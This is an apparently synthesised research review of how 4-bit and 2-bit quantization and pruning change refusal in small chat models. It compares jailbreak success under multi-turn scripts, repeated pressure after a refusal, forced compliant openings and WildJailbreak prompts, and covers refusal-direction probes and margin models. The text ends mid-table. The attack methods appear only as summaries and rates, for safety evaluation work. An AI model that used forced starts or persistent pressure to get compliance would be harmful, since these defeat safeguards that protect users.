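Banterhearts' *Technical Report 139* (2026) tests multi-turn attacks on four small models at six GGUF quantization levels. It uses 50 harmful requests, each asked plainly and through seven multi-turn scripts, one of which is a control with harmless earlier turns. The scripts are the same for every build, so the test avoids the problem of prompts tuned to the original model. It includes no 16-bit models and uses Q8_0 as the baseline.

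The table gives the percentage of requests answered, again measured by phrase matching. The multi-turn figures are averages of the reported rates for the seven scripts.

| Model | Plain: Q8_0 / Q4_K_M / Q2_K | Multi-turn: Q8_0 / Q4_K_M / Q2_K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 / 8 / 68 | 1 / 5 / 61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26 / 18 / 12 | 3 / 1 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 / 36 / 90 | 19 / 25 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 / 4 / 60 | 49 / 63 / 87 |

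At Q2_K, three of the four models complied much more often with plain requests and also complied more under multi-turn scripts. The two increases were similar for Llama-3.2-1B, at 62 and about 59 points, but far apart for Llama-3.1-8B, at 76 and 18. The fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, complied less often with plain requests and already refused nearly everything under the scripts.

Compression did not increase compliance more under scripted multi-turn attacks than under plain requests. On average, compliance rose by 7.9 points per bit removed for plain requests and 5.4 points for multi-turn attacks, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.70). However, with only four models, the test could detect only a large difference.

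A low answer rate on plain requests can mislead even before heavy compression. At Q8_0, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 2% of plain requests but 98% under one of the jailbreak scripts. Because that script already worked almost every time, it could not reveal further damage at lower precision.

### When the user keeps asking

The biggest change at about 4 bits appears in a second experiment. After a model refused a plain request, Banterhearts sent eight follow-up messages that pressed it to reconsider, and counted the refusal as broken if any of the eight replies lacked a refusal. The table shows how many of the initial refusals were broken.

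| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 of 47 | 34 of 46 | 16 of 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 37 | 13 of 41 | 41 of 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 of 43 | 32 of 32 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 of 49 | 36 of 48 | 3 of 20 |

Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each lost only one initial refusal between Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, but the share of refusals that broke under pressure rose from 17% to 74% in Llama and from 10% to 75% in Qwen. A tester who sent only plain requests would have approved both 4-bit builds. If the labels are right, the increase would be a serious loss of safety specific to one jailbreak style.

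There is reason to doubt them, because the phrase matcher and a language-model judge in this experiment agreed on only 43% of the Q8_0 replies they both labelled and 33% of those at Q4_K_M. The judge was a fairly small model, so its labels may be wrong too. Kadadekar also found that the wording of refusals varies more in dangerous builds, and a phrase matcher could mislabel refusals with new wording as compliance.

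The broken refusals also differ between the two models. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B still refused 79% of the follow-up messages, so a typical broken conversation contained only two or three replies without a recognised refusal. Some of those replies could be refusals in unfamiliar words. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B refused only half of the follow-ups, and its broken conversations averaged more than five such replies, which unfamiliar wording is less likely to explain. The two models' conversations at Q8_0 and Q4_K_M contain about 1,500 follow-up replies, few enough for people to label by hand.

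## Does a change under one jailbreak style predict the change under another?

A change under one jailbreak style often does not predict the change under another. The best-controlled test so far is Kaya's study of November 2026, which compared 4-bit builds with their originals under a forced start and on ordinary jailbreak prompts. One build complied more often than its original under the forced start but not on the jailbreak prompts. Another complied with far fewer jailbreak prompts than its original but showed no change under the forced start.

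### Two settings and an 8-bit control

Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build of each uses plain rounding of each weight to the nearest level, the default method in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers.

In the forced-start setting, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. These tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal removed, so every build of a model continued the same words. Kaya made this the primary test because Qi and colleagues (2025) had found that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. A weakened refusal should therefore be easiest to detect there. The test is not meant as a realistic attack, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly.

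In the free-start setting, the models wrote their own replies from the first word. They were given 400 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection based on jailbreak tactics seen in real use. Kaya had first explored a separate set of 200 WildJailbreak prompts and kept these 400 for the final test.

Every build answered the same prompts as its original, and the significance tests use only the prompts where the two replies received different labels. Kaya set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but the record of this is in a private repository, not a public registry.

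Each model also has an 8-bit build as a null comparison, where no real change is expected. The 8-bit builds predicted harmless text almost exactly as well as the originals, but at most 35% of their forced-start replies matched the original's token for token, and up to a tenth of the labels changed. The overall rates moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all within the range expected from chance. Rerunning the original produced identical text every time, so the software did not cause the differences. Kaya had the models always choose the most probable next token, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and change the rest of the reply.

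The 4-bit builds changed about twice as many labels: 18.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, 18.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 8.0% for Qwen3-4B. Kaya calls these changes churn, and even this much does not necessarily indicate damage. Deployed chat models usually pick tokens partly at random, and Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, observe that safety evaluations usually treat that randomness as a fixed detail. When Kaya used random sampling, two runs of the same original model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4%, only 3.0 and 0.5 percentage points more. A count of individual lost refusals is therefore largely noise, and the net shift is a better measure.

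The null result applies only to 8-bit weights. When Xu and colleagues stored the KV cache in one 8-bit format, Qwen-2.5-7B lost almost a third of its refusals.

### Neither large shift appears in the other setting

The table gives the 4-bit shifts in percentage points. A positive number means that the build complied more often than the original.

| Model | Held-out jailbreak prompts | Forced start | Gap |
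|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 | 5.4 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A significant result and a non-significant one can still be close together, so the gaps between the settings need their own test. From the top row down, they are about 3.0, 3.8 and 2.4 standard errors wide if the two sets of prompts are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. Measuring the changes in odds instead of points would not remove the gaps, because a rise and a fall have opposite signs on every scale.

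The direction of the Qwen2.5-3B result is better established than its size. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand across the three models, without knowing which build wrote each reply. Among the Qwen2.5-3B pairs where the judge had labelled only one reply harmful, the harmful reply came from the 4-bit build in 34 and from the original in 9. But the judge labelled only 21.1% of that model's replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. The judge's "harmful" labels were mostly right, so it must have missed about half of the harmful replies. With those error rates, a true rise of about 14 points would appear as the 6.2 points the judge reported. Kaya's labels give a rise of 19.4 points, with an interval that includes 14.

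The length limit explains much of this disagreement but probably did not cause the shift, which persisted when Kaya raised the limit from 128 to 384 tokens on a subset of 150 prompts. Still, Kaya was the only annotator and saw both replies side by side. The jailbreak results have no human labels. On those results, the fall for Llama-3.2-3B was smaller, at 7.2 points, when a second model, Llama Guard 3, was the judge.

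### Is it the forced start or the prompts?

The two settings differ in who writes the start of the reply and in what the model is asked, so either difference could explain the results in the table. Kaya partly separated these differences by rerunning the 400 jailbreak prompts with a stock compliant phrase at the start of the reply.

When the start of the reply was forced, the fall for Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The prompts were the same, so the fall depends on the model writing the start of its own reply. However, a forced start also raises the original model's compliance, so the two tests have different baseline rates.

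Qwen2.5-3B behaved differently. When both versions of the model started from the stock phrase, the 4-bit build complied 4.3 points more often than the original on the 562 harmful requests and 3.3 points less often on the jailbreak prompts. Neither shift is significant after correction. But the opening was the same for both sets of prompts, and the two shifts differ by 7.6 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the kind of prompt probably matters for this model. Kaya concludes more cautiously that the shift seems to need a strongly compliant start and may also depend on the prompts.

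With no forced tokens, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with the 562 requests rose from 1.6% to 4.3% after compression. Compliance also rose with forced starts, by more than twice as many percentage points. The odds of compliance, however, rose more for plain requests (2.7-fold) than under eight forced tokens (1.5-fold). The rise on plain requests did not predict the result for jailbreak prompts, where compliance did not rise.

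For Llama-3.2-3B, the change on plain requests predicted the change on jailbreak prompts but not the change under the forced start. Compliance with plain requests fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, which multiplies the odds of compliance by 0.68. On jailbreak prompts the odds were multiplied by 0.65. These ratios are close, but the plain-request change is a net difference of only 11 replies and is not significant after correction.

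One other 4-bit build showed partial transfer, with compliance changing in the same direction everywhere but by different amounts. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to MXFP4, a format that stores each weight as a very short floating-point number, lowered compliance by 5.0 points on plain requests, 4.1 under the eight-token forced start and 16.0 on the jailbreak prompts. The 4.1-point figure is the least certain.

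Kaya also compared the 4-bit shift on SORRY-Bench questions with the shift on reworded versions of them, which comes closer to isolating a single jailbreak style. Kaya found no difference in any of the three models. However, for Llama-3.2-3B, the interval for the difference runs from −5.6 to +7.9 points, compared with an overall shift of −5.0, so Kaya could have missed a considerable difference.

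### Fewer jailbreaks answered, and fewer harmless requests too

Kaya also tested 250 safe requests from XSTest and 210 benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak, to check whether the 10.3-point fall in compliance with jailbreaks was an improvement in safety. The table gives the change in compliance, in points, for each 4-bit build on these requests and on the harmful ones.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, safe | Jailbreak, harmful | Jailbreak style, benign |
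|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.7 | +6.4 | −2.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −2.0 | +0.4 | −10.3 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | −1.2 | +3.8 | +8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused 15.2% of benign requests written in jailbreak style, up from 9.5% before compression. The odds that it answered fell to 0.59 times their original value for these requests and to 0.65 times for harmful jailbreaks. The drop was therefore about the same whether or not the request was harmful. The compressed model has not become better at recognising harm, and it will now refuse some legitimate requests that the original would have answered.

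The pattern looks similar in the other two models. Qwen3-4B answered more prompts written in jailbreak style, especially benign ones, but barely changed on plain requests. Qwen2.5-3B answered more plain requests, both harmful and safe, but barely changed on jailbreaks. In these three models, the change seems to be related more to the style of the prompt than to whether its aim is harmful. If so, testing a model on one style would be a poor way to infer how it changed on another.

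The evidence only suggests this, though. Kaya did not preregister the tests on benign jailbreak-style prompts, and of those three results, only the one for Qwen3-4B (p = 0.0003) would clearly remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The rise on safe plain requests for Qwen2.5-3B narrowly misses significance after its own correction.

### Size or pattern?

Two things could explain shifts like these. Refusal might be fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model in the same direction. If so, every 4-bit build of that model should shift the same way. Alternatively, the direction might depend on exactly which weights the rounding raises and which it lowers.

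To tell these apart, Kaya made false rounding errors. Kaya altered the real errors in several ways, added them to the original weights and stored the results at 16 bits, without any further rounding. The figures below are for a weight of 0.234 that rounds to 0.2:

- The mirror image reverses the sign of every error, so the weight becomes 0.268.
- Half and double size keep the sign, so it becomes 0.217 or 0.166.
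- The shuffled versions keep the same error values within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights. Kaya made three.
- The Gaussian versions replace the errors with random noise, scaled so that each row of weights moves by the same total amount as before. Kaya made three of these as well.

As a check, Kaya also added the unaltered error. This reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 and −10.7 points, so storing the weights at 16 bits made little difference.

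The next table gives the shifts for the two models that had changed, each in the setting where it had changed.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

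The six random versions produce average shifts close to zero, +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The mirror image shifts each model in the opposite direction from the real build. Neither mirror-image shift is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real build's shift. The shift grows roughly linearly as more of the real error is added.

This is how a small change to a smooth function behaves. Let *f* be the model's tendency to comply in some setting, *W* its weights and *E* the error. Then

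*f*(*W* + *E*) ≈ *f*(*W*) + *g* · *E*,

where *g* lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise compliance, and *g* · *E* is the sum of the products over all weights. Reversing *E* reverses the shift, and halving *E* halves it. Random errors give positive and negative sums that average out to zero, although any single one can be well away from it.

The formula also suggests why a shift might not transfer. Each jailbreak style has its own list *g* because the model is processing different text. If two lists differ enough, the same error can raise compliance under one style and lower it under the other. Kaya ran the controls for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B only in the settings shown, so the study does not show how often an error of this size shifts compliance in the same direction in both settings.

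The approximation is not perfect. The average of the real and mirrored shifts gives the part that does not reverse with the sign. For Llama-3.2-3B, this is −3.3 points, up to a third of the total. The three shuffled versions also average −4.8 points, about half the real shift. Llama-3.2-3B may therefore generally tend to refuse more when disturbed, in addition to the effect of the specific error.

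Six random versions are also too few to show that real rounding errors are unusual. The shift caused by the real errors lies outside the range of all six in both models, but in Llama-3.2-3B it is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could have come from the same distribution by chance. The controls establish only that the size of an error does not determine which way refusal moves.

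The half-size version of Llama-3.2-3B had only about 0.5% higher perplexity on harmless replies, so a perplexity check would almost certainly have passed it, even though its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

### Other 4-bit methods

If the specific error matters, other 4-bit methods should give different shifts, and they do. AWQ reproduced the rise in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the fall in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model much (−1.2 and +2.5 points), although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.2 points. Kaya excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it was badly broken.

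Using more bits per weight does not explain why Q4_K_M did well. An mlx-lm build with smaller groups also uses 5.0 bits per weight, but it raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.1 points. Of the formats Kaya compared, MXFP4 reduced likelihood the most for all three models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour almost unchanged (−0.7).

Some effects of these builds are predictable. Three of the five real 4-bit methods in Llama-3.2-3B lowered its compliance with jailbreaks, and none raised it significantly. The weight errors from MXFP4 are almost unrelated to those from the default method (a median cosine similarity of 0.07, where 0 means unrelated), but MXFP4 changed compliance in the same direction and by more. That fits better with a general tendency in the model than with a separate coincidence for each method.

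On ordinary text, the errors of different compression methods are much more closely correlated. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Two methods' errors on the same web text samples had an average correlation of 0.82, so passages with large errors under one method tend to have large errors under another.

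These results are compatible with Kaya's. A passage can be fragile under every method even if the methods push it in different directions, and refusals may work the same way. Kaya cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared real 4-bit errors with random noise and found that the refusals that broke were the model's weakest. It may therefore be possible to predict from the original model which requests are at risk, but not the direction of the net shift.

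Forced starts have also revealed damage at lower precision. Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Quantization Breaks the Format*, wrote compliant openings into the model's turn in GGUF builds. According to Kaya, they found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Their title attributes the damage to the chat format, the markers that mark whose turn it is. Kaya also found a failure of this kind. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B did not end its turn and invented the user's next message. No other build that Kaya tested for this did so. The forced-start results in *Conclusive Report 134-137* are less comparable because that project seems to have put the compliant opening in a text wrapper around the request, not in the model's own turn.

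### The refusal direction moves without the behaviour

Kaya looked for an internal measurement that would predict the shifts. The obvious candidate was the refusal direction, the pattern of activations linked to refusing. For each build, Kaya measured how far the model's internal state lay along that direction as it began to write, and compared the value with the original model's. A lower value should accompany more compliance.

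Under the forced start, the value was 0.80 lower for 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B than for the original model. The drop was 0.36 with half the compression error and 2.16 with double. With the error reversed, the value rose slightly. In Llama-3.2-3B, which refused more jailbreaks, the value rose by 0.13.

But the value also fell where behaviour did not change. In Qwen2.5-3B under the forced start, MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61 and one Gaussian version lowered it by 0.66, but neither made the model more compliant. On the jailbreak prompts, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42, more than it did under the forced start, and compliance did not rise. The double-size version of Llama-3.2-3B had the largest change in behaviour, but its value rose.

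Across all the builds in each setting, the correlation between this measure and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which could be due to chance, and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is barely significant. Kadadekar's probes had a similar problem, since the refusal direction looked almost the same in builds that refused and builds that did not. A developer cannot yet use this measure in place of a behavioural test.

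### Why audits of the same model can disagree

The simplest explanation for conflicting audits is that they tested different builds. An audit of Llama-3.2-3B on these jailbreak prompts would find more refusals with mlx-lm's default build and no clear change with Q4_K_M. With only forced starts, it would find no change in the default build either. All three findings would be correct. Kaya counts Prasad and Pal among the audits that found either little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusals. That result does not conflict with the large losses Kadadekar found.

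In the controls, random noise of the same size as the change from quantization did not consistently make Kaya's models comply more, and some of it made Llama-3.2-3B comply less. These results also count against treating quantization as plain noise, although Li and colleagues describe it as noise that gradually shifts a model's boundaries and degrades its safeguards.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, objects that developers rely on the full-precision model's safety evaluation for compressed builds and rarely test those builds again. Kaya's results extend the objection to relying on another 4-bit build's evaluation, which is no safer.

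Three models from two developers are too few to show how common such shifts are, or whether they shrink in larger models. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models, reports that quantization raised the attack success rate of a 7B model by 4.4 points on AdvBench and 3.0 on a second set of harmful requests, while a 13B model's rate fell by 0.7 and 2.0. It concludes that larger models have enough spare capacity to absorb the rounding. That may be true, but random errors of equal size changed Llama-3.2-3B's result by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a gap of about 5 points between two models could come from their particular rounding errors. Isolating the effect of size would require testing several builds of each model.

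## Do different harms share one mechanism that compression could damage?

A chat model seems to use shared mechanisms across different kinds of harm, both to refuse requests and to write harmful replies. There is much less evidence that compression damages these mechanisms as a unit. Even if it did, the loss of safety would look unequal across harms, because a model refuses some kinds of request by a wide margin and others only narrowly.

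### One direction for refusal

The idea of a shared mechanism owes much to Arditi and colleagues, who described the refusal direction in 2024. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain how to find it. As a model reads a request, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract the second average from the first. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and the researchers keep the candidate that does best on two tests:

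- Erasing the direction from the model's activations should make it answer harmful requests.
- Adding the direction should make it refuse harmless ones.

If one direction controlled every refusal, damaging it would weaken refusal in all harm categories. But Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found that a model represents "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" along different directions, and that a jailbreak can suppress the second while leaving the first in place. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three possible states for a quantized model, which may recognise harm and refuse, recognise harm and comply, or no longer recognise harm. Losing the link between recognition and refusal would probably affect all harms, while losing recognition might affect only the harms that are hard to spot.

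Researchers also disagree about whether refusal uses one direction or several. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, which studies KV cache quantization, argues that each account is right for some models. Depending on their training after pretraining, some models concentrate refusal in a few channels (single positions in the lists of numbers), while others spread it out. Refusal collapses if its channels overlap with the outliers, the channels whose unusually large values force coarse rounding, and survives if they don't. On this account, safety loss could carry over across harms more in some models than in others, since a model with concentrated refusal is more likely to lose it for every harm at once.

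Statistical evidence also suggests that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of closed models. A single underlying factor accounted for most of the differences in safety, and Koyejo interprets it as this shared mechanism. But the same pattern would appear if some developers trained their models more heavily on every kind of harm. Comparing models also doesn't show what happens when one model's weights are changed.

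### The direction in compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili looked for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct. They quantized each model with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. They also pruned half the weights, either by size alone (magnitude pruning) or with Wanda. They calibrated Wanda on either ordinary instructions or harmful requests that Llama-2 had refused.

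Every compressed model still had a direction that passed both tests. The table shows how similar that direction was to the original model's and, for the pruned models, how many of 100 AdvBench requests succeeded.

| Model and compression | Cosine similarity to original direction | Plain requests answered | Answered with an optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
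| Llama-2, AWQ | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary text | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, refused requests | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3, original | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3, LLM.int8() | 0.990 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3, AWQ | 0.994 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary text | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |
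| Llama-3, Wanda, refused requests | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original direction. But they report attack results only for the pruned models, so they haven't tested this explanation. Among the pruned models, similarity to the original direction predicts safety poorly. Two pruned versions of Llama-2 have almost the same similarity (0.351 and 0.337), but one answers 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. In Llama-3, the pruned version whose direction changed less lost more safety.

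Some of the low similarities may also come from the method, because directions taken from different layers or token positions can differ even without compression. The similarity was at least 0.90 when the best direction stayed at the same layer and token position as in the original model, and at most 0.73 when it moved.

The Llama-2 version calibrated on ordinary text also lost more safety under some jailbreak styles than others. The attack success rate rose by one point for plain requests and by 15 points for optimised suffixes. A single refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee equal losses under every style.

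Kadadekar found the opposite mismatch using probes: the direction was almost unchanged in builds that had lost most of their refusals. This could be because researchers compute the direction as the difference between the average internal states for harmful and harmless requests. If compression shifts the internal state by the same vector for every request, that difference stays the same and the cosine similarity is exactly 1, even though every state may now be closer to compliance. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would not change if compression halved the gap between the two averages.

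Kaya measures how far each state lies along the direction. This could detect such a shift, but it did not reliably predict behaviour either. In addition, Chhabra and Khalili's direction is an average over requests pooled from four test sets, so it could hide damage limited to one kind of harm.

### Weights that several harms share

The most direct evidence that different harms share a mechanism comes from research on how models write harmful replies. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 for weights that a model needs to produce harmful text but not to perform ordinary tasks.

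They first removed refusal from a copy of each model and collected its replies to 412 AdvBench requests. They then gave every weight *W* in the model the score

*I*(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*.

*L* is the loss on the harmful replies, which is high when the model assigns them low probability. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −*I*(*W*), so a weight with a negative score helps produce the harmful replies. For example, a weight of 0.234 with a derivative of −3 scores about −0.70, and removing it would raise the loss by about 0.70.

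Many such weights also matter for harmless text. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and replies, this time ignoring the sign of the score to protect any weight with a large effect. They then set to zero the weights that were in the top fraction *q* for harmful replies but not in the top fraction *p* for ordinary ones. They chose *p* and *q* on separate validation data.

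The remaining weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. Removing them sharply reduced harmful output under a range of jailbreaks. When the researchers forced the start of an answer, the pruned models went back to refusing. When the researchers also removed refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model, did not have this effect.

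Most ordinary abilities survived, although instruction following declined somewhat. The pruned models also refused more harmless requests, including questions about personal finance.

To test transfer between harms, Orgad and colleagues used five categories from the benchmark HEx-PHI: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. They used examples from one category to choose which weights to prune, then tested the pruned model on another category. They first removed examples that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing transfer from malware to privacy violation. They skipped any pair of categories with fewer than 50 examples left.

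Removing the weights identified from any single category of harm substantially reduced harmful output in the others. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions. All the transfer tests used models with refusal removed and the start of the response forced, so a general rise in refusals is unlikely to explain the result.

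This is strong evidence that different harms share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that a loss of refusal would carry over from one kind of harm to another. Orgad and colleagues removed the model's ability to write harmful replies, so if compression damaged the same weights, harmful replies would become rarer. Refusal seems to depend on other weights, because the researchers could impair either ability while leaving the other largely intact. Refusal also depended on a narrow band of neighbouring layers, while the ability to write harmful text was spread more widely.

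Orgad and colleagues also chose weights whose removal would push the loss in the same direction. By contrast, quantization changes almost every weight, and its errors have mixed signs, so the effects of those errors on harmful replies could largely cancel out.

The weights that matter most for a behaviour may not be in the layers where quantization does the most damage. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one layer at a time, with random noise or quantization, and measured how much safety weakened. The most sensitive layers differed from those highlighted by Wanda and SNIP, the pruning score that Orgad and colleagues adapted.

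### Equal damage, unequal losses

Even if compression weakens one shared refusal mechanism, the losses could still differ between harm categories. To illustrate why, we can assign each request a margin that measures how firmly the model refuses it, where the model complies if the margin is below zero. We assume that the margins in each category follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that compression lowers every margin by 0.5.

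| Mean margin in the category | Complies before | Complies after | Rise | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 3.1 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 points | 2.4 |

The damage is the same in every row, but when safety loss is measured in percentage points, the category with a mean margin of 1 seems to lose about thirty times as much as the category with a mean margin of 3. When it is measured in odds, the category with a mean margin of 3 seems to lose the most.

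The rows could also be jailbreak styles. If role play lowers the mean margin for some kind of harm from 3 to 1, the same compression would raise compliance by half a percentage point for plain requests and by 15 points under role play.

Shifting every margin by the same amount fits one set of category results well. When Hasan and colleagues pruned 20% of Llama-2's attention weights, refusal rates rose by 4.7 to 8.4 points in all five categories. Raising every margin by 0.18 reproduces all five rates to within about 1.5 points. At 30% sparsity, lowering every margin by 0.14 misses the cybercrime rate by 5 points, but the errors across the five categories could still be due to chance. Every category used the same ten jailbreak templates, which weakens the fit as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism.

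### Do weakly held refusals break first?

If compression moves margins by a limited amount, the refusals that fail should be those whose margins were already close to zero. Razan and Shivam's results, as summarised by Kaya, fit this prediction, since the weakest refusals were the ones that broke. They measured the margin on the first token of the reply. They also found that random weight noise predicted fewer changed decisions than actually occurred, so real rounding errors had some effect that their noise model did not include.

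Decisions other than refusals show the same pattern. Hua and colleagues found that bias answers flipped mainly where the original model had been uncertain. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies quantized reward models, which score replies and so pick the better of two. It treats quantization as random noise with standard deviation σ, added to a margin *m*. The probability that the decision flips is then

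Φ(−|*m*| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for a tie, 16% for a margin of one σ and 2% for a margin of two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins below two σ.

Random noise and a general drop in margins affect safety differently, however. A drop in margins raises compliance in every category, while noise moves every compliance rate towards 50%, because it turns some refusals into compliance and some compliance into refusals. In the example above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise compliance from 16% to 19% in a category with a mean margin of 1, and lower it to 81% in a category where the model already complied with 84% of requests.

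*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that the effect of quantization closely matched pure noise in models that generate many tokens at once. On mathematics problems, 47% of near-ties flipped in one model and 51% in another, with no preferred direction. Refusals may behave differently from tokens in a mathematics answer, because safety training might leave refusals more exposed to a push in one direction.

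Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a third account, based on sixteen language models. They found that quantization shrinks decision margins roughly in proportion to their size, and that the effect differs between kinds of decision. Shrinkage alone can't turn a refusal into compliance, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. That would also require noise or a downward shift.

Shrinkage could also make a model easier to jailbreak without changing its replies to plain requests. Suppose a jailbreak subtracts 1 from every margin. The model would still refuse a request with a margin of 1.1, but if compression first shrinks that margin to 0.88, the jailbreak succeeds. If compression weakened the jailbreak's effect by the same proportion, the model would still refuse.

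Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, ran a small test on a different kind of model, one with 421 million weights that chooses between named options. Compression shifted its margins by a roughly constant amount, which does not support shrinkage. When a decision that changed under 4-bit quantization was paired with one that didn't, the changed decision had the smaller original margin 91% of the time. A straight-line rule for the margins predicted the share of changed decisions to within 1.1 points for quantization, but was off by up to 9 points for methods that removed layers or weights. The margin model may therefore describe quantization better than pruning.

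Khan and Tiwari also found that 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on familiar kinds of task and 21.4% on unfamiliar ones, where the model was close to guessing. If refusals behave the same way, compression would do the most damage to refusals of harms that safety training covered thinly.

*HiFA4* (2026) also reports smaller margins after 4-bit quantization of attention, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. Its margin is the gap between the model's first and second choices, which is always positive, so a general fall could mean either that margins shrank toward zero or that they all dropped by the same amount.

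### Which inputs does rounding disturb most?

The simple model also assumes that compression disturbs every request equally. This is unlikely, because some passages are fragile under many quantization methods. Chang and colleagues found that the magnitude of the original model's residual stream helped to predict which passages were fragile, and that these passages depended on precise values in the late layers. Safety could therefore fail on a request because its margin was small or because rounding disturbed it unusually strongly. The study used ordinary web text, so we don't yet know whether any harm category or jailbreak style is especially prone to large errors.

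### What a common drop in margins can't explain

Compression sometimes raises margins. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports that after 4-bit quantization, the rate at which models wrongly refused safe requests rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The increase should not have occurred if compression always made models more compliant. The margin model fits both results only if the direction of the change can differ between models, and it does not explain why the direction would differ.

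Changes within one model are a harder test. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with jailbreak prompts, and raising every refusal margin by 0.27 reproduces that drop in compliance. The table applies the same increase to the build's other results.

| Requests | Original answers | 4-bit build, predicted | 4-bit build, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
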